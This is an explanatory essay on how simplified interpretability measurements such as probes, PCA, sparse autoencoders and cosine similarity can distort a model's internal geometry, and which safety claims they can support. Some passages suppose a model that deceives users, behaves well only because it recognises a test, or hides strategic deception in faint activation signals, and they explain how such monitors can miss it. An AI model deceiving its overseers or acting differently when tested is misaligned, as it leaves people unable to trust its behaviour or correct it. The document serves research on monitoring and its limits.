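# Simplified Measurements of AI Model Internals: When They Support Safety Conclusions

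## What a simplified measurement of a model's internals is, and how it can distort

A simplified measurement of an AI model's internals is any summary that leaves out some of the information in the numbers inside the model. It may be a single score, a position on a chart or a list of labels. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs, depend on such summaries because nobody can make sense of the raw numbers by reading them. Safety teams also want them because they might reveal problems that the model's text may not show, such as a pleasant answer that deceives the user, or good behaviour that occurs because the model has recognised a test. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count hidden deception among the failures that standard behavioural safety measures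 do not handle robustly. But because these summaries are incomplete, they can give a false picture of how the model arranges its information.

### Activations as points in a space

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called its activation, which the next layer transforms. In current models the list has thousands of entries. A plain-language guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten uses only three in its example, in which a researcher feeds a tiny network many sentences about cats, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35).

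Three numbers can be the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space, so each input to the tiny network corresponds to a point. A real model's inputs correspond to points in a space with thousands of dimensions, where the same formulas give distances and angles. Representational geometry is the arrangement of these points, including how far apart they are, in which directions they differ, and whether they form clusters or curves.

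Many of the field's tools rely on a guess about this arrangement, called the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space, so that moving along the direction means more of the concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give the textbook example, in which starting from the point for "king" and adding an arrow that represents the change from male to female leads to a point near "queen". On this view, an activation *h* is roughly a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by a strength: *h* ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + … The strong version of the hypothesis is that all of a model's concepts work this way, and the weak version is that some do. A single counterexample would refute the strong version, but the weak version is much harder to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity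 is definite only when it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the set of inputs.

A room has only three mutually perpendicular directions, so if each concept has its own direction, a fourth must overlap with at least one of the others. Many researchers think that language models store far more concepts than they have dimensions. This is called the superposition hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues stress that it remains unproven for large models. If it is true, concept directions overlap, and a measurement of one concept also picks up a little of the concepts it overlaps with.

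A concept may also be represented by a curve or surface, which researchers call a manifold, instead of a direction. This may be true of concepts that take many values, such as temperature, age and the day of the week. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) represents the activation as a sum of points on several manifolds. A straight direction is then the special case where the manifold is a ray.

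### What each tool keeps and discards

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels, for instance several hundred honest answers and several hundred dishonest ones. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. With weights (1, −1, 0), the cat activation (0.8, 0, 0.35) scores 0.8, but so do (2.8, 2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 50), because the score measures only an activation's position along one direction. The weights define that direction, which is perpendicular to the flat boundary between "yes" and "no". *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) points out that most studies report only the probe's accuracy, although the directions of several probes carry information about how their concepts relate.

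The difference-of-means direction needs no training. A researcher averages the activations for each of two classes of input and subtracts one average from the other. Suppose that sentences about cats average (0.8, 0, 0.35) and sentences about other things average (0.2, 0.3, 0.35). The direction from the second average to the first is (0.6, −0.3, 0). The third number is 0 because it was 0.35 for every sentence and had nothing to do with cats. (The blog's own "cat direction" runs from zero to the cat average, so it would include the third number. The blog also calls its method a linear probe, which is common in loose usage.) A difference-of-means direction keeps the gap between the two averages but discards how widely each class is spread, the shape of that spread, and any smaller clusters within it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a variant that restores some of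 this information by correcting for how the activations vary within each class.

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the direction along which the activations spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Researchers typically plot the activations along the top two directions. The plot shows the broad layout but omits every direction in which the points differ only slightly.

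To compare two directions, researchers mostly use cosine similarity. They multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. It depends only on the angle, so (0.8, 0, 0.35) and (8, 0, 3.5) count as identical. In a space of *d* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√*d* in size, which is roughly 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Two concepts can therefore have a cosine near zero even if nothing in the model separates them. Lee and colleagues recount that this objection weakened an earlier claim that independent concepts lie at right angles.

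A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that researchers train on another network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list *z* whose entries are almost all zero, and its decoder rebuilds *x* from *z*. Each entry of *z* is a feature with its own direction in the activation space, and the set of these directions is the dictionary. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁, where *x̂* is the rebuilt activation. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, weighted by *λ*.

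The toy activation shows how the penalty on total strength affects which directions the dictionary learns. If the dictionary has one direction for the first number and another for the third, it can rebuild (0.8, 0, 0.35) with strengths 0.8 and 0.35, a total of 1.15. A dictionary with a direction pointing straight at the cat average needs only that feature, at strength 0.87. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but training favours the second because its total strength is lower. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is active. The resulting list gives the names and strengths of a few features, but omits whatever the decoder failed to rebuild and how the features lie relative to one another. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the geometry somewhere in its full set of features, and that the loss comes when people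 interpret the features one at a time.

Unlike the other tools, steering changes the activation. While the model runs, researchers add a multiple of a direction, or remove the part of the activation that lies along it, and see how the output changes. Adding twice the direction (0.6, −0.3, 0) to the cat activation gives (2, −0.6, 0.35), and removing that direction from the cat activation leaves (0.16, 0.32, 0.35). Both operations leave the part of the activation at right angles to the direction unchanged. Steering still simplifies, because it treats the concept as a single direction that works the same way on every input.

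### Four distortions

A measurement distorts when it implies a geometry different from the model's. Discarding information does not by itself cause distortion, since a score used only as a score implies very little about that geometry. Problems start when someone treats the summary as a complete description of the model's internals.

The simplest way a measurement can distort is by dropping dimensions. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first varies between −10 and 10 with the text's topic, the second varies between −5 and 5 with its length, and the third is 0.1 for harmful requests and −0.1 for harmless ones. The next layer multiplies the third number by 100 and uses the result to decide whether to refuse. A two-dimensional PCA chart will show topic and length, but harmful and harmless requests will overlap, so a reader would conclude that the model does not distinguish them. *Representation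 biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to an assumption in many common analyses that the amount of variation a signal produces is a good proxy for its importance. A linear probe trained on labelled requests would have found the third number, so the distortion depends on the tool as much as on the model.

Measuring along a straight line flattens a concept that the model represents as a curve. Suppose the seven days of the week lie at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, and each day is scored by its position along the line from the centre through Monday. Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday both score −0.22, and Thursday and Friday both score −0.90, so the score cannot distinguish the two days in each pair. Averaging also loses the shape, because the mean of all seven days is the centre of the circle, where no day lies.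 Besides circles, Lee and colleagues list spirals and concentric shells among the non-linear shapes that researchers have reported.

A measurement can also pick out the wrong direction. Marks and Tegmark describe how this can happen even when the data is labelled correctly and contains no hidden correlation. In their example, truth lies along one direction, and another feature that varies independently of truth lies along a second direction not quite perpendicular to the first. Logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear probe, tilts the probe away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature. The probe can still separate true statements from false ones very well, but anyone who mistakes its direction for the truth direction and steers the model along it will change the other feature too.

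The last distortion is specific to SAEs, which can split one concept into several features or merge several concepts into one. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates splitting with a toy circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features divide the same circle into ever shorter arcs, with each feature active only on its own arc. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling, and distinguish it from dilution, a messier form in which many redundant features with mixed roles are active at each point. Splitting can also leave gaps in what a feature covers. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S fails to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over part of the general feature's direction. An example of merging is a single feature that responds to both the financial and river senses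 of "bank". Because of splitting and merging, the number of features on the list does not reliably indicate the number of concepts in the model.

### Five kinds of safety claim

People use these measurements to support claims of quite different kinds, and often in the same breath.

A detection claim is a claim that a single input shows X. For example, a company may run a probe on every chatbot conversation and send those that score above a threshold to a human reviewer as likely requests for help with a weapon. Such a claim requires only a score that is higher when X is present.

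An absence claim is a claim that the model does not do X. For example, a safety team searches for features related to deception before a release, finds none active while the model carries out its tasks, and reports that the model was not deceiving anyone. This conclusion depends on the low reading, so the measurement has to cover every form the deception could have taken inside the model, including forms that nobody had labelled.

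A comparison claim is about two models, or two versions of one model, and has the form "model A has more X than model B." For example, a developer might report that a model's average score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell after further training. This comparison assumes that the score means the same thing in both versions. If training only rotated the concept's direction from (1, 0, 0) to (0.6, 0.8, 0), the old probe will read 0.6 instead of 1, even though the concept is as strong as before.

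A cause claim is a claim that X drives the behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well in a test scenario that tempts it to misbehave, and its developers suspect it did so because it recognised the test. To check, they suppress the direction associated with evaluation awareness and run the scenario again. A probe reading could not show whether recognising the test caused the good behaviour, because an activation may hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a probe can read a property, whether the model's answers express it, whether the activations that carry it influence the output, and whether anyone can use it to steer the model.

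Finally, a meaning claim is that the measurement tracks X rather than something related to X. Astral Codex Ten raises the case of a happiness direction, which might track either the model processing text about happiness or a state that functions as the model's own happiness. Similarly, in lie detection, a truth probe may respond to how probable a sentence is rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of likely and unlikely text with no factual content to check for this.

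Someone who says "the deception score stayed low, so the model was honest" is making an absence claim and a meaning claim, and perhaps also a comparison if they are reassuring someone about a new version. Each claim needs its own support, and a given distortion may weaken one more than another, so safety work has to establish which distortions matter for which claims. In the flattened week example, a threshold of 0.8 on the folded score picks out Monday without error, but the score is no evidence that Tuesday and Sunday are the same day to the model.

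## The mathematics of a distorted measurement that still gives the right answer

Scoring the days of the week along a single line can show whether a day is Monday without distinguishing Tuesday from Sunday. A measurement is enough to answer a question if any two activations with the same reading also have the same answer. It can meet this condition while badly distorting distances, angles and shapes, or fail it while preserving a property that matters to a researcher.

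### What a flattened circle loses

Each day on the circle of weekdays has two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle from Monday. Projecting onto the line through Monday keeps only the cosine. An angle and its negative have the same cosine, so every day except Monday shares its score with another day. Tuesday (51.4°) and Sunday (−51.4°) both score 0.62, Wednesday scores the same as Saturday, and Thursday scores the same as Friday.

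Even a more powerful tool, such as a large neural network, cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday from these scores alone, because both days have a score of 0.62 and the same input gives the same output. Adding randomness does not help, because both days would then produce the same mix of answers. If all seven days are equally common, the highest possible accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, which comes from always getting Monday and one day in each pair right. Doing better requires going back to the activation. Projecting it onto a line at right angles to the first gives the sine, which is 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday, and the two scores together determine the position on the circle.

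Whether two days get exactly the same score depends on the choice of line. Tilting the line about 13 degrees towards Tuesday gives seven different scores, from 0.97 for Monday to −0.97 for Friday, so without noise a lookup table could recover every day. The order along the line would be Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. However, the closest days would be only 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 on the circle, so a little noise would make them hard to tell apart. For something that varies continuously, such as the time of day, no tilt avoids ties, because points that mirror each other across the line always get the same score.

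Each question can also have its own line. Along the line that passes midway between Saturday and Sunday, both weekend days score 0.90 and the next highest score is 0.22, so a weekend probe would classify every day correctly. Seven separate probes, one for each day, would also make no errors. But nobody could tell from these accuracies that the days form a circle, an arrangement that researchers have found in real language models.

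### The best detector points away from the concept

Real activations are noisy, so the scores of two classes usually overlap, and what matters in practice is how well a measurement separates them. In a simple model, the activations for harmful and harmless requests form two Gaussian clouds, bell-shaped in every direction, with different centres but the same shape. The difference between the centres is *d*, and the covariance matrix *S* describes how much the activations within each cloud vary in each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. If harmfulness shifts every activation by the same amount, *d* is that shift and points in the concept's own direction.

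A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the best detector. It ranks each activation *x* by how much more probable *x* is under the harmful cloud than under the harmless one. No other ranking, linear or not, catches more harmful requests at the same rate of false alarms. For a Gaussian cloud with centre *μ*, the logarithm of the probability density is −½(*x* − *μ*)·*S*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*) plus a constant, where *S*⁻¹ is the inverse of *S*. Subtracting the harmless version from the harmful one cancels the term *x*·*S*⁻¹*x*, which both contain, and leaves

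log ratio = (*S*⁻¹*d*)·*x* + constant.

The best detector is therefore a linear probe with weights *S*⁻¹*d*. These weights point along *d* only if *d* lies along one of the cloud's axes. Otherwise, multiplying by *S*⁻¹ tilts them away from directions in which activations vary a lot within each class.

The statistician R. A. Fisher introduced the formula in 1936. Marks and Tegmark applied it to the study of truth in language models, and proved that for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data also gives *S*⁻¹*d*. They also explain the formula geometrically. Stretching and squeezing the space until the clouds are round makes the line between their centres the best direction for a detector, and converting that detector back to the original coordinates gives *S*⁻¹*d*.

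An example in two dimensions shows how large the tilt can be. Let *d* = (2, 0) and *S* = 0.25·*I* + 4*uu*ᵀ, with *u* = (0.8, 0.6). The first term is a little noise, equal in all directions. The second is a nuisance, perhaps how technical the wording is, that moves activations back and forth along *u* with a standard deviation of 2. It varies in the same way in both classes and so carries no information about harm. Multiplying out gives

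*S* = [2.81, 1.92; 1.92, 1.69],

with a semicolon between the rows. Its determinant is 1.0625, and *S*⁻¹*d* points along (1.69, −1.92), which is 48.7 degrees away from *d*.

To compare the two directions as detectors, take any weights *w* and subtract the score of a random harmless request from the score of a random harmful one. The result is Gaussian with mean *w*·*d* and variance 2*w*·*Sw*. AUROC is the chance that it is positive:

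AUROC = Φ(*w*·*d* / √(2*w*·*Sw*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The concept's own direction, *w* = (1, 0), gives Φ(2/√5.62) = Φ(0.84), or 0.80. The optimal weights give Φ(3.38/√3.59) = Φ(1.78), or 0.96.

The second coordinate has a large negative weight even though its average is the same in both classes. Technical wording raises both coordinates, so the second indicates how much of the first is due to wording, and subtracting it cancels most of this nuisance. The concept's own direction has a cosine of 0.80 with the nuisance direction, compared with only 0.08 for the optimal direction. Since the log ratio depends on *x* only through the optimal score, that score keeps all the activation's information about the class, while the score along the concept's own direction loses some of it.

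Neuroimaging researchers met this problem earlier. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, which records how strongly the signal appears in each measurement channel. In their simplest example, one channel picks up a brain signal plus a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the distractor. The best filter subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights (1, −1). The weights are equal in size even though the second channel contains no brain signal, so a surgeon who used them to locate the signal might operate in the wrong place.

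Haufe and colleagues also show that, for a single signal, multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data gives its pattern. In the example above, *S* times (1.69, −1.92) is (1.0625, 0), which lies exactly along *d*. (They use the covariance of all the data rather than the covariance within each class, but for the optimal weights both give the same direction.) Errors in the filter carry over to the recovered pattern. If technical wording were more common in harmful requests, *d* itself would also contain some of the nuisance, and this conversion would not remove it.

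Mistaking the filter for the pattern matters when someone uses the weights to edit activations. In the example, removing the part of each activation that lies along *d* makes the two clouds identical, so no detector can do better than an AUROC of 0.5. If the part along the optimal weights is removed instead, a new detector can still reach 0.70. Marks and Tegmark found a related gap when they steered LLaMA-2-13B to treat false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model becomes as confident in the false statements as it is in true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the example is a better guide to the kind of error than to its size.

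### When the nuisance changes

Now suppose we apply the detector to new data. The requests no longer differ in how technical they are, but they come in two languages, and the difference in language shifts activations along (0.8, −0.6) by as much as the difference in wording did before. The concept's direction and the background noise stay the same, so the only change to *S* is that 1.92 becomes −1.92.

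| Weights | AUROC, nuisance along (0.8, 0.6) | AUROC, nuisance along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the concept's own direction | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (1.69, −1.92), optimal on the original data | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| (1.69, 1.92), optimal on the new data | 0.68 | 0.96 |

The negative weight that used to cancel the nuisance now adds to it, so the variance of the old detector's score within each class, *w*·*Sw*, rises from 1.8 to 26.7, and AUROC falls to Φ(3.38/√53.4) = Φ(0.46), or 0.68.

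For safety work, the left-hand column means that a detector's accuracy is poor evidence about where the model represents a concept. A company that only wants to flag harmful requests doesn't need to know this, and should prefer 0.96 to 0.80. But the right-hand column shows that the extra accuracy depends on the nuisance behaving as it did in the training data. This dependence is one of several reasons detectors can fail under distribution shift. A detector that uses the concept's own direction, *d*, can fail too. Its AUROC held steady here only because both nuisances add the same variance along *d*. If the nuisance had lain along *d* itself, AUROC would have fallen to 0.75.

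The table also shows that comparing probe directions can mislead. The optimal detectors for the two datasets are 97 degrees apart (cosine −0.13), even though the concept's direction is the same in both. Someone who trained a probe on each dataset and compared the directions might wrongly conclude that the model represents harm in two unrelated ways.

Marks and Tegmark handled the trade-off by correcting the difference of means by the covariance when they tested on held-out statements from the training dataset, and using the plain difference on other datasets. Haufe and colleagues saw the same instability in brain recordings, where filters from one person in one session often differed considerably while the patterns stayed relatively stable. They suggest combining a known pattern with the covariance of the new data to get a new filter. In the example, this restores the AUROC to 0.96. It needs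 no new labels, because the covariance of the unlabelled mixture leads to the same direction. However, it assumes that *d* still holds for the new data, which unlabelled data cannot confirm. It also requires estimating the covariance matrix, which has over eight million distinct entries when there are 4,096 dimensions.

### Angles that depend on the coordinates

Another weakness of cosine similarity is that a network's outputs may not determine it. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems, which give every user and every item a vector and predict the user's interest from the dot product. Suppose two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (2, 5). The predictions are 7 and −3, and the cosine between the items is 0. Now multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the first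 coordinate of every user by 3. The items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (2/3, 5). The predictions are still 7 and −3, but the cosine between the items is now 0.8. Dividing the items' first coordinate by 3 and multiplying the user's by 3 would also have preserved the predictions, but the cosine would have been −0.8.

Whether a trained system has this freedom depends on its training objective. Steck and colleagues analysed two common ones. The first penalises only the product of the user and item matrices, so every such rescaling is an equally good solution. If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one of these rescalings makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. The second objective penalises each matrix separately, which fixes the cosines, but it remains open whether those values best reflect meaning. The proofs cover only linear models,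 though Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) attributes misleading cosine similarities to the training objective rather than the cosine itself. Bouhsine argues that keeping every item vector at length 1 during training removes the freedom to rescale, but setting the lengths to 1 afterwards does not. His proof overlooks cases where rescaling preserves the lengths. For example, multiplying the first coordinates of (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 leaves both vectors at length 1 but changes their cosine from 0 to 0.5. His conclusion will usually hold, because no single rescaling preserves every length when many items point in varied directions. He concedes that the problem remains in deep networks, where dropout, weight decay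 and similar techniques each select a scaling at each layer and their combined effect is hard to see.

Rescaling the activations does not change the scores from a retrained linear probe. If one coordinate triples, retraining the probe as *S*⁻¹*d* divides the matching weight by three, which leaves every score the same. But the 49-degree angle in the example does depend on the coordinates, because the concept's direction and the best detector coincide in coordinates that make the clouds round. A change of coordinates preserves the shift that the concept causes and the score that each input receives, but not necessarily the angle between two directions. Anyone who uses the angle between two concepts' directions to argue that the concepts are related or unrelated therefore also needs a reason to trust the coordinates in which it was measured.

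### Why linear readouts work at all

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) offers an explanation for why a weighted sum can find anything useful in a network with many nonlinear steps. The explanation is based on the architecture of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Much of the communication inside a transformer is linear. An attention head multiplies activations by a fixed matrix when it copies information from one token to another, and the final step multiplies an activation by another fixed matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The paper argues that a feature that passes through such a linear interface has to lie in the same subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) in every context.

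This is a reason to expect linear readouts to work, but the theorem behind it covers only features that, by definition, some weighted sum can recover. Because the weights are the same in every context, a fixed direction follows almost immediately from this definition. Whether deception or evaluation awareness is such a feature remains an empirical question. Saurez and colleagues also exclude features that act by changing which tokens an attention head draws on, where activations multiply each other. They also do not establish when the subspace is a single line. A later layer can combine several weighted sums nonlinearly, so a model could use the whole circle of weekdays even though no projection onto a single line preserves it.

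In their most informative experiment, they trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing its usual linear output step with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circular structure even without the linear output step, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. Ordinary language models do have a linear output step, but the result is still relevant to claims that information is absent from a model, because the activations contained the information even in the runs where the linear probe failed.

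In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) consider two models that give identical output scores on every input and whose final-layer activations have the same number of dimensions. They prove that if neither the activations nor the output weights leave any dimension unused, a single invertible linear map (a combination of rotating, stretching and shearing) converts one model's final activations into the other's. If the output step also has constant terms, the map may include a shift. A model's outputs therefore determine its final-layer geometry only up to such a map, which leaves much more freedom than the rescalings of Steck and colleagues.

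Lee and Kondor then ask which kinds of probe give the same results after any such map. They require the possible scores to form a linear family with finitely many parameters, which keeps the probe too simple to solve the task by itself. Only the families of polynomials up to some fixed degree qualify. Degree 1 gives linear probes with a constant term, and degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of coordinates. A probe restricted to a few coordinates, such as individual neurons, does not qualify, because a change of coordinates can spread the same information over all the coordinates.

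By the theorem, linear probes are the simplest useful family whose success does not depend on the coordinates. It does not follow that models represent concepts linearly, or that a concept is absent when a linear probe fails. Lee and Kondor demonstrate this with two hidden values, each +1 or −1, embedded in 64 dimensions. A linear probe does no better than chance at telling whether the two values are equal, while a degree-2 probe is always right. The two classes have the same average, so *d* is zero and so is *S*⁻¹*d*. They differ only in their covariance, so the quadratic terms that cancelled in the Gaussian derivation no longer cancel.

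A safety property can have the same structure. Lee and Kondor define a policy mismatch as complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one, so a mismatch depends on the combination of the request's risk and the response's refusal. A weighted sum of a risk score and a refusal score detected mismatches with an AUROC of 0.906, and a probe that could also use their product reached 0.976.

The theorem about identical outputs covers only the final layer, and Lee and Kondor note that middle layers may allow other changes of coordinates. Many safety probes read middle layers. For instance, Marks and Tegmark used layer 15 of the 40 layers in LLaMA-2-13B.

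Lee and Kondor also specify what a set of probes misses. Any change to an activation at right angles to all the probes' weight vectors leaves every score the same. In one experiment, they used 11 probes for toxicity, jailbreaking and other kinds of harm. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, 11 probes leave at least 4,085 dimensions in which activations can differ without affecting any reading, and no later analysis of the readings can recover the difference. Much of that space may contain nothing relevant to safety, but the probes cannot establish that, so a claim that something is absent needs evidence beyond their readings.

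## Tests on networks whose workings are known or random

The mathematics of projections shows what a simplified measurement can lose. To find out how much is lost in practice, researchers need a network whose workings they already know, and nobody understands a large language model well enough for this. They therefore train small networks on tasks they design, or generate artificial activations by a known procedure. They also apply their tools to networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so any learned concept that a tool finds in one is a false positive.

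### Simplified versions of a bracket-matching model

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next bracket in sequences such as ([]{}). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The training set had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The models had two layers with one attention head each, and the way they solved the task resembled a human-written algorithm for it. The first layer computed how deeply nested each bracket was, and the second layer used the depth to find the unmatched bracket.

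An attention head gives each token two vectors, a query and a key. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with each available key, and draws most of its information from the tokens with the highest dot products. Friedman and colleagues tested three simplifications of this step in the second layer. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA, kept only the few strongest directions in the queries and keys. Clustering replaced each query or key with the nearest of a limited number of typical ones. One-hot attention left the vectors unchanged but made the head draw only on the token with the highest dot product. The researchers ran the models with each simplification and checked whether the predictions changed.

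With only four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time when the pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model diverged from it considerably. On sequences with deeper nesting, the original got about 75% of its predictions right. Even eight dimensions were too few to match it, and the simplified model did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. Anyone who mistook the simplified model for the original's real method would therefore have predicted failures that did not happen. Clustering produced similar gaps.

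The strongest directions seem to hold coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. At moderate depths, when the original or simplified model made a mistake, it typically attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low, as expected if it could distinguish odd from even depths but not, say, 3 from 5. Beyond depth ten, the two models made different mistakes, so the simplified model explained some of the original's errors at familiar depths but not its errors at new ones.

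One-hot attention had the opposite error. It matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. In some of these sequences, the original gave the most attention to the right bracket but too much to others, and one-hot attention removed that interference. This kind of error would worry a safety team more, because a team relying on the simplified model would overestimate the original's reliability.

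Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD test on a more realistic task, predicting the next character of computer code. They trained transformers with four layers and 16 attention heads on Java functions, then simplified one head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. But agreement was not visibly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because the surrounding text in human-written code also gives clues about which bracket comes next.

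The size of the gap also depended on what the model was predicting. It was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. For repeated names, reducing one head to 16 dimensions cut agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. This head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The simplification changed predictions most when the model had to pick out one exact item from the context.

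Part of the problem may be that the researchers chose the SVD directions and clusters using 1,000 training sequences. Including deeper sequences might have helped. But Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can be present in the data and still account for so little of the variation that the simplification drops it.

### Equal importance, unequal variance

In experiments published in 2024, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a small network to answer two yes-or-no questions about strings of ones and zeros. One answer depended on an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the inputs can compute, and the other on a hard feature, which requires several nonlinear steps. The network learned to answer both questions perfectly on new data, and it computed both answers from its second-to-last layer with the same kind of linear readout. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance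 in that layer, while the hard one explained only about 5%.

This trained network shows the same problem as the invented example in which a PCA chart hid the difference between harmful and harmless requests. In the top principal components, the activations clustered clearly by the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible influence. As in that example, a linear probe would have found the hard feature, but only if a researcher had known to label the data for it, and PCA is most attractive when researchers don't know what to look for.

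The imbalance also affects comparisons between models. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similar a model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then checks whether the same pairs are similar in another model. By this measure, a network trained on both questions was very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. In another test, networks that had all learned the same hard tasks were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. A developer who finds high similarity between two versions of a language model therefore can't rule out that the newer version has learned something new and complicated.

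The researchers traced the imbalance to two main causes. The first is that networks tend to learn simple features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The second is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several non-equivalent ways. For example, a network detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on can draw its internal boundaries in different places, and each choice spreads the signal differently over the dimensions. Features that were common in the training data also took up more of the variance than rare ones. If language models behave similarly, a rare and complicated behaviour such as strategic deception might leave a faint trace even where it controls the output, but the researchers did not test this.

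Giving every direction equal weight would not solve the problem. All but two dimensions of the layer in the two-question network make no difference to the output, so equal weighting would mostly amplify noise. Lampinen and colleagues also report similar biases with cosine similarity, which depends less obviously on variance.

Homomorphic encryption, a method of calculating with encrypted data, is Lampinen and colleagues' most extreme example of a system whose internal states give little clue to what it computes. An accountant could use it to add up encrypted salaries without being able to read the figures or the total, which only the owner of the key could decrypt. Every intermediate value is present in the computer but encrypted, so a system can compute with information that no simple readout can recover. This does not mean that language models encode information in this way. Homomorphic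 encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and the researchers suggest that such limits may push both brains and artificial networks towards simpler formats.

Lampinen and colleagues still consider the analysis of representations useful, because the features it finds can be real. The easy feature did drive half of the network's answers, and the network looked similar to the easy-only network because the two shared a computation. But the analysis may miss other features, and intervening on the ones a researcher has found does not test for those. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as fully as possible and checking whether the known features account for all of it. In the two-question network, this check would have left half of the answers unexplained, so a researcher would have known to keep looking. The check cannot be complete for a language model, because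 nobody can list all the behaviour that needs explaining.

### Scoring the recovery of known factors

Even when researchers know the correct answer, the score they use to measure how well a representation matches it can mislead them. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) examines whether standard scores can show that a network has recovered the variables, or factors, that generated its data. One of its examples is an electrical circuit with four factors: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. A network receives only sensor readings and produces a list of numbers, called codes. Ideally, each code would track one factor.

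The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different code, choosing the pairs that correlate most strongly, and averages their correlations. *R*² is the share of the factors' variance that a linear probe predicts from all the codes together. A third score, DCI-D, measures whether each code is useful for predicting only one factor. To test these scores, Joshi and colleagues wrote formulas for the codes instead of training a network, so they knew what each score should be.

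MCC failed in several ways. When the factors were strongly correlated, it approached 1 even for codes that each mixed all the factors. If temperature and current always rise and fall together, a mixture of the two correlates well with both. MCC also gave a perfect score to a representation that kept only one of ten independent factors, because it averaged over only the pairs it could form. The *R*² for the same representation was about 0.1.

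MCC also gave low scores to good representations. If a factor is an angle and the codes store its sine and cosine, as in the circle of weekdays, neither code matches the factor alone. When factors were spread over several codes in this way, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although the codes had lost no information. DCI-D handled this case well, but its weakness was that scores for codes that mixed the factors rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of codes grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors.

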